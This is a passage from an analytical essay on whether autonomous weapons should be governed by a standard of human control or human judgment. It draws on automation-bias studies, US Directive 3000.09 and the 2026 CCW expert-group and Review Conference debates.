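Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to search an area 100 kilometres across for six hours and destroy any mobile radars it finds. Recent surveillance shows no civilians near any likely target. Engineers have tested the weapon thoroughly, and its operators know its limits. The duration is realistic, since Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the Harpy NG, a successor to the Israeli Harpy, can search for up to nine hours.

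At launch, this weapon meets all three of the primer's criteria. Four hours later, an enemy crew parks its radar next to a hospital, and the weapon dives into the radar. The commander had sufficient information if "the action they are taking" is the launch, but not if it is the strike. Whether the weapon meets the criteria therefore depends on which action is meant, and Horowitz and Scharre left that open.

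The rival proposals lead to clearer answers. Article 36 would require a new human judgment before the weapon moved from one attack to another. Amoroso and Tamburrini would place the weapon at level 5 and reject it. It would do badly on time under Cook's test, and also on geography unless the area was desert or open sea, so it would need excellent discernment. Crootof would presumably ask what the commander would do without the weapon. If the alternative was heavier bombing, insisting on more human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

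### Do people use the information they have?

The criteria assume that well-informed operators will exercise judgment. Psychologists have identified two ways they may fail to: automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when it deserves trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give an example of algorithm aversion. They write that in 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

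Horowitz had tested these tendencies earlier with Lauren Kahn. In a study published in a journal in 2024, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for only seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

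People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know a little. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right. But switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it includes people who correctly accepted good advice.

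Kahn and colleagues addressed this in their 2026 paper by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
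|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to the primer, because the other two include trials in which that mistake was impossible. It also adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice performance, which was much better among the cadets. Cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

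This gives some support to the training criterion, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years after the public did, and had never run an air defence battery in a war. They were less likely than the public to follow bad advice, but no more likely to accept good advice. The measure of accepting good advice is rough, since someone who keeps their original answer may be confident in it without distrusting the AI.

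The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. These errors matter especially for supervised weapons, whose operators may have nothing to do until something goes wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override the machine's decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of omission with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A weapon that does well in testing could therefore leave its operators less prepared for its failures.

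## Should the standard be human control or human judgment?

The United States has never adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard. Its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that predates Article 36's paper by five months. Horowitz and Scharre have both worked on that policy. Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted it in 2012, and Horowitz was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the department revised it in January 2023.

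### What the American standard requires

The policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the version in force in March 2026. The directive requires designers to make sure commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over every weapon it covers, autonomous or not. It does not forbid autonomous weapons.

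In an August 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level could differ between weapons, between war at sea and on land, or between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that judgment in this sense does not require manual control. People have to help decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and someone has to determine that the use will be careful and lawful. They could do all of this before launch.

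Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. Testers have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. Operators need training and an interface that is easy to understand. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers have to test it again.

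Senior officials must also approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the department to notify Congress. The directive does not apply to mines.

The rule on time and area looks a lot like a requirement of control. If a weapon must stop when it reaches limits that a person set, that person controls it in at least one important respect. But the Pentagon decides for itself what level of judgment is appropriate, and an outsider would struggle to show that it chose wrongly.

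Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani interpret the directive more strictly in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), writing that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The Congressional Research Service's account fits the directive's wording better. It describes no such general duty and distinguishes autonomous weapons from supervised ones that an operator can halt.

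### The case for control

In September 2026, Norway's delegate argued that a judgment about an attack is of little use if nobody can make the weapon follow it. The delegate was speaking at the last session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that had been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records the debate. The delegate reasoned that if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, the person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so a commander may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

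Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard for how people behave, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander could study the target area diligently, conclude in good faith that an attack would be lawful, and then launch a weapon that nobody can restrain. That commander would still satisfy a rule that required only careful judgment.

This distinction helps clarify the case of the six-hour radar search, in which the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital after the weapon is launched. Under Norway's standard, it matters whether the commander could still have called the weapon back or narrowed its targets once the law required a new decision. A commander who could do neither may still have done enough under a standard of judgment alone.

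### The case for judgment

Singapore's delegate objected that a duty to give effect to human judgment "throughout the operation of the system" seemed to imply constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Such control would also be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

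American delegations have made a broader case, which Mako and Al-Thani summarise. They say that IHL already requires human judgment in distinction, proportionality and precautions, that a fixed standard of control could put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. A defence against drones might need less human input in the moment than a weapon loitering over a city, so a single threshold would not suit both.

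The objection about constant control is a good one against ICRAC's 2014 standard and Sri Lanka, whose delegate wanted real-time control. It does not apply to Norway or Pakistan, which both supported wording that expressly ruled out any need for constant direct control. Norway also accepted that a decision before activation would sometimes be enough.

Finland's point is harder to answer, since a right to reconsider can't be used once nobody can reach the weapon. But engineers and commanders have some choice about when that happens. An air-to-air missile reaches its target soon after launch, but a weapon that searches for hours could check in with its operators, or stop after one hour instead of six, unless jamming or the mission makes this impractical.

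Human control can also fail as a standard. According to Mako and Al-Thani, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war, and operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. On their account, the operators had control in the narrow sense that they could reject a target, but they had very little time to exercise judgment. Mako and Al-Thani use the case to question the American standard, but it is just as much a problem for the view that a human veto is enough.

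### How much of the dispute is verbal?

In 2014 Article 36 treated terms such as "meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment" as near equivalents, and governments have since used "control" to mean very different things. Russia is the clearest example, because it accepts the campaigners' preferred word but rejects nearly everything they want it to require. A week after the GGE finished, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that human control was an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

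The Americans moved partway in the other direction. In March 2026 their delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September, as Pakistan's delegate recalled, they were proposing that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this and thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, but it still disagreed about what "giving effect" required, for the reason it had given about care and capacity.

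The choice between "control" and "judgment" reflects a real disagreement about what happens after launch. If a careful decision beforehand is always enough, a state may launch a weapon that nobody can restrain for hours. If people must also be able to act on later judgments, some of those weapons would need a communications link, tighter limits or a shorter mission.

Despite its title, the primer sets out three criteria that fit a standard of human judgment better than one of human control. Only the third mentions "effective control", and Horowitz and Scharre expect design, testing and training to provide it, much as Directive 3000.09 does. None of the three requires that anyone be able to redirect or recall a weapon.

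Reading "effective control over the use of the weapon" more strictly, to cover the whole attack, would bring the criteria closer to Norway's position. But it would fit poorly with the primer's own examples, which include torpedoes and missiles that choose their final course without human help.

### "Control and human judgment"

The GGE worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the wording then under discussion. Belgium's delegate later pointed out that this wording was already a compromise for countries that had first wanted meaningful human control.

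At the September session, the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment", which meant that "human" described only the judgment. Israel, the United Kingdom and Japan supported the change for different reasons.

Israel had objected to "human judgment and control" because readers might take it as a single concept that implied ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Its delegate said people could exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Israel also opposed a sentence in the chair's proposal that required people to determine, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL. It feared this would require a human determination for each use, which it said IHL does not demand.

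The British delegate argued that armed forces control people and equipment in many ways, and called human mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls that may be needed. For Britain, it mattered that people made the legal judgments and that measures of control then put those judgments into effect. Japan supported this link between judgment and control. Its delegate also agreed with the African group that judgment comes before control, but oddly gave this as a reason to put control first.

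Pakistan drew the more natural conclusion that judgment should also come first in the text, but it was more worried that the word "human" was missing before "control". People set a weapon's area, duration and targets, and they keep the ability to switch it off. If the text said "human judgment" but only "control", a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself.

Finland's intervention suggests that this point mattered. Its delegate said that after the point of no return for human control, an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still abort the attack. This might be a very useful safety feature, but it is control by a machine, and under the reversed wording a state could count it towards the requirement.

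Norway called even the old phrase a major concession and was "very skeptical" of the new one. It thought "human control" made clear that people must interpret the law, apply it to the facts and be able to direct the weapon accordingly. It would accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs kept that meaning. Human Rights Watch, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), also asked states to put "human" before both words.

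China and Pakistan wanted the original order back. Bulgaria, Canada and Denmark had supported the old wording but could accept the new one. Most delegates who spoke treated the paragraphs as a package.

The International Committee of the Red Cross offered a way to avoid the argument. In its view, existing IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A commander could meet this requirement without a live link to the weapon by restricting the types of target, the area and the duration beforehand, provided those limits were strict enough for the location.

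A standard of control over effects would cover the primer's missile defences, whose crews do not approve each shot. Such control would be harder to show for a weapon that searches over land for a long time. The Red Cross noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so states would still have to decide how strict those limits should be.

They also disagreed about whether such limits were compulsory. The Red Cross called the draft's measures a minimum that states must not present as optional. Israel wanted to call them examples to use "where appropriate", and Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

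The American delegation took a position in between. It said that IHL's rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It objected that one sentence of the draft said only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, when the law requires them to do so as necessary. It also proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement after launch. That is a concession to the case for control, but a state that builds a weapon without a communications link could say that intervening was never feasible.

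### What the group adopted

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, which renumbered the paragraph on control from 36 to 35. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The chair had stopped the clock that evening so that talks could continue, which may be why Human Rights Watch (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The reversed phrase was still in use a week later, when the chair presented the report and described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey had said on the record that it interpreted references to "control and human judgment" as creating no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and not requiring constant direct human control.

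Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" in the same paragraph means a group the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz had made almost the same distinction in February 2015.

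In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called the definition a mixed success. The definition covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together", and in a network of sensors and weapons that combination may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then be sure in advance which parts make up the weapon. This would complicate the primer's criterion on testing and training, which depends on engineers having a particular weapon to test.

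Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Dropping predictability is a serious loss for either standard, because a person who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot properly judge the attack or control its effects. Part of the idea seems to remain, since the chair's summary mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

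### Two more years

The report left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding agreement. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. Austria warned that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the remaining issues.

In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. A protocol would be a treaty, binding on the states that joined it. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that seven countries had wanted to finish a draft in 2027.

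The conference ended early on 21 November with only a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. Around 100 countries had supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the new rules would be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials now think states should be ready to start a separate process outside the CCW, whose rules let a single country block an agreement.
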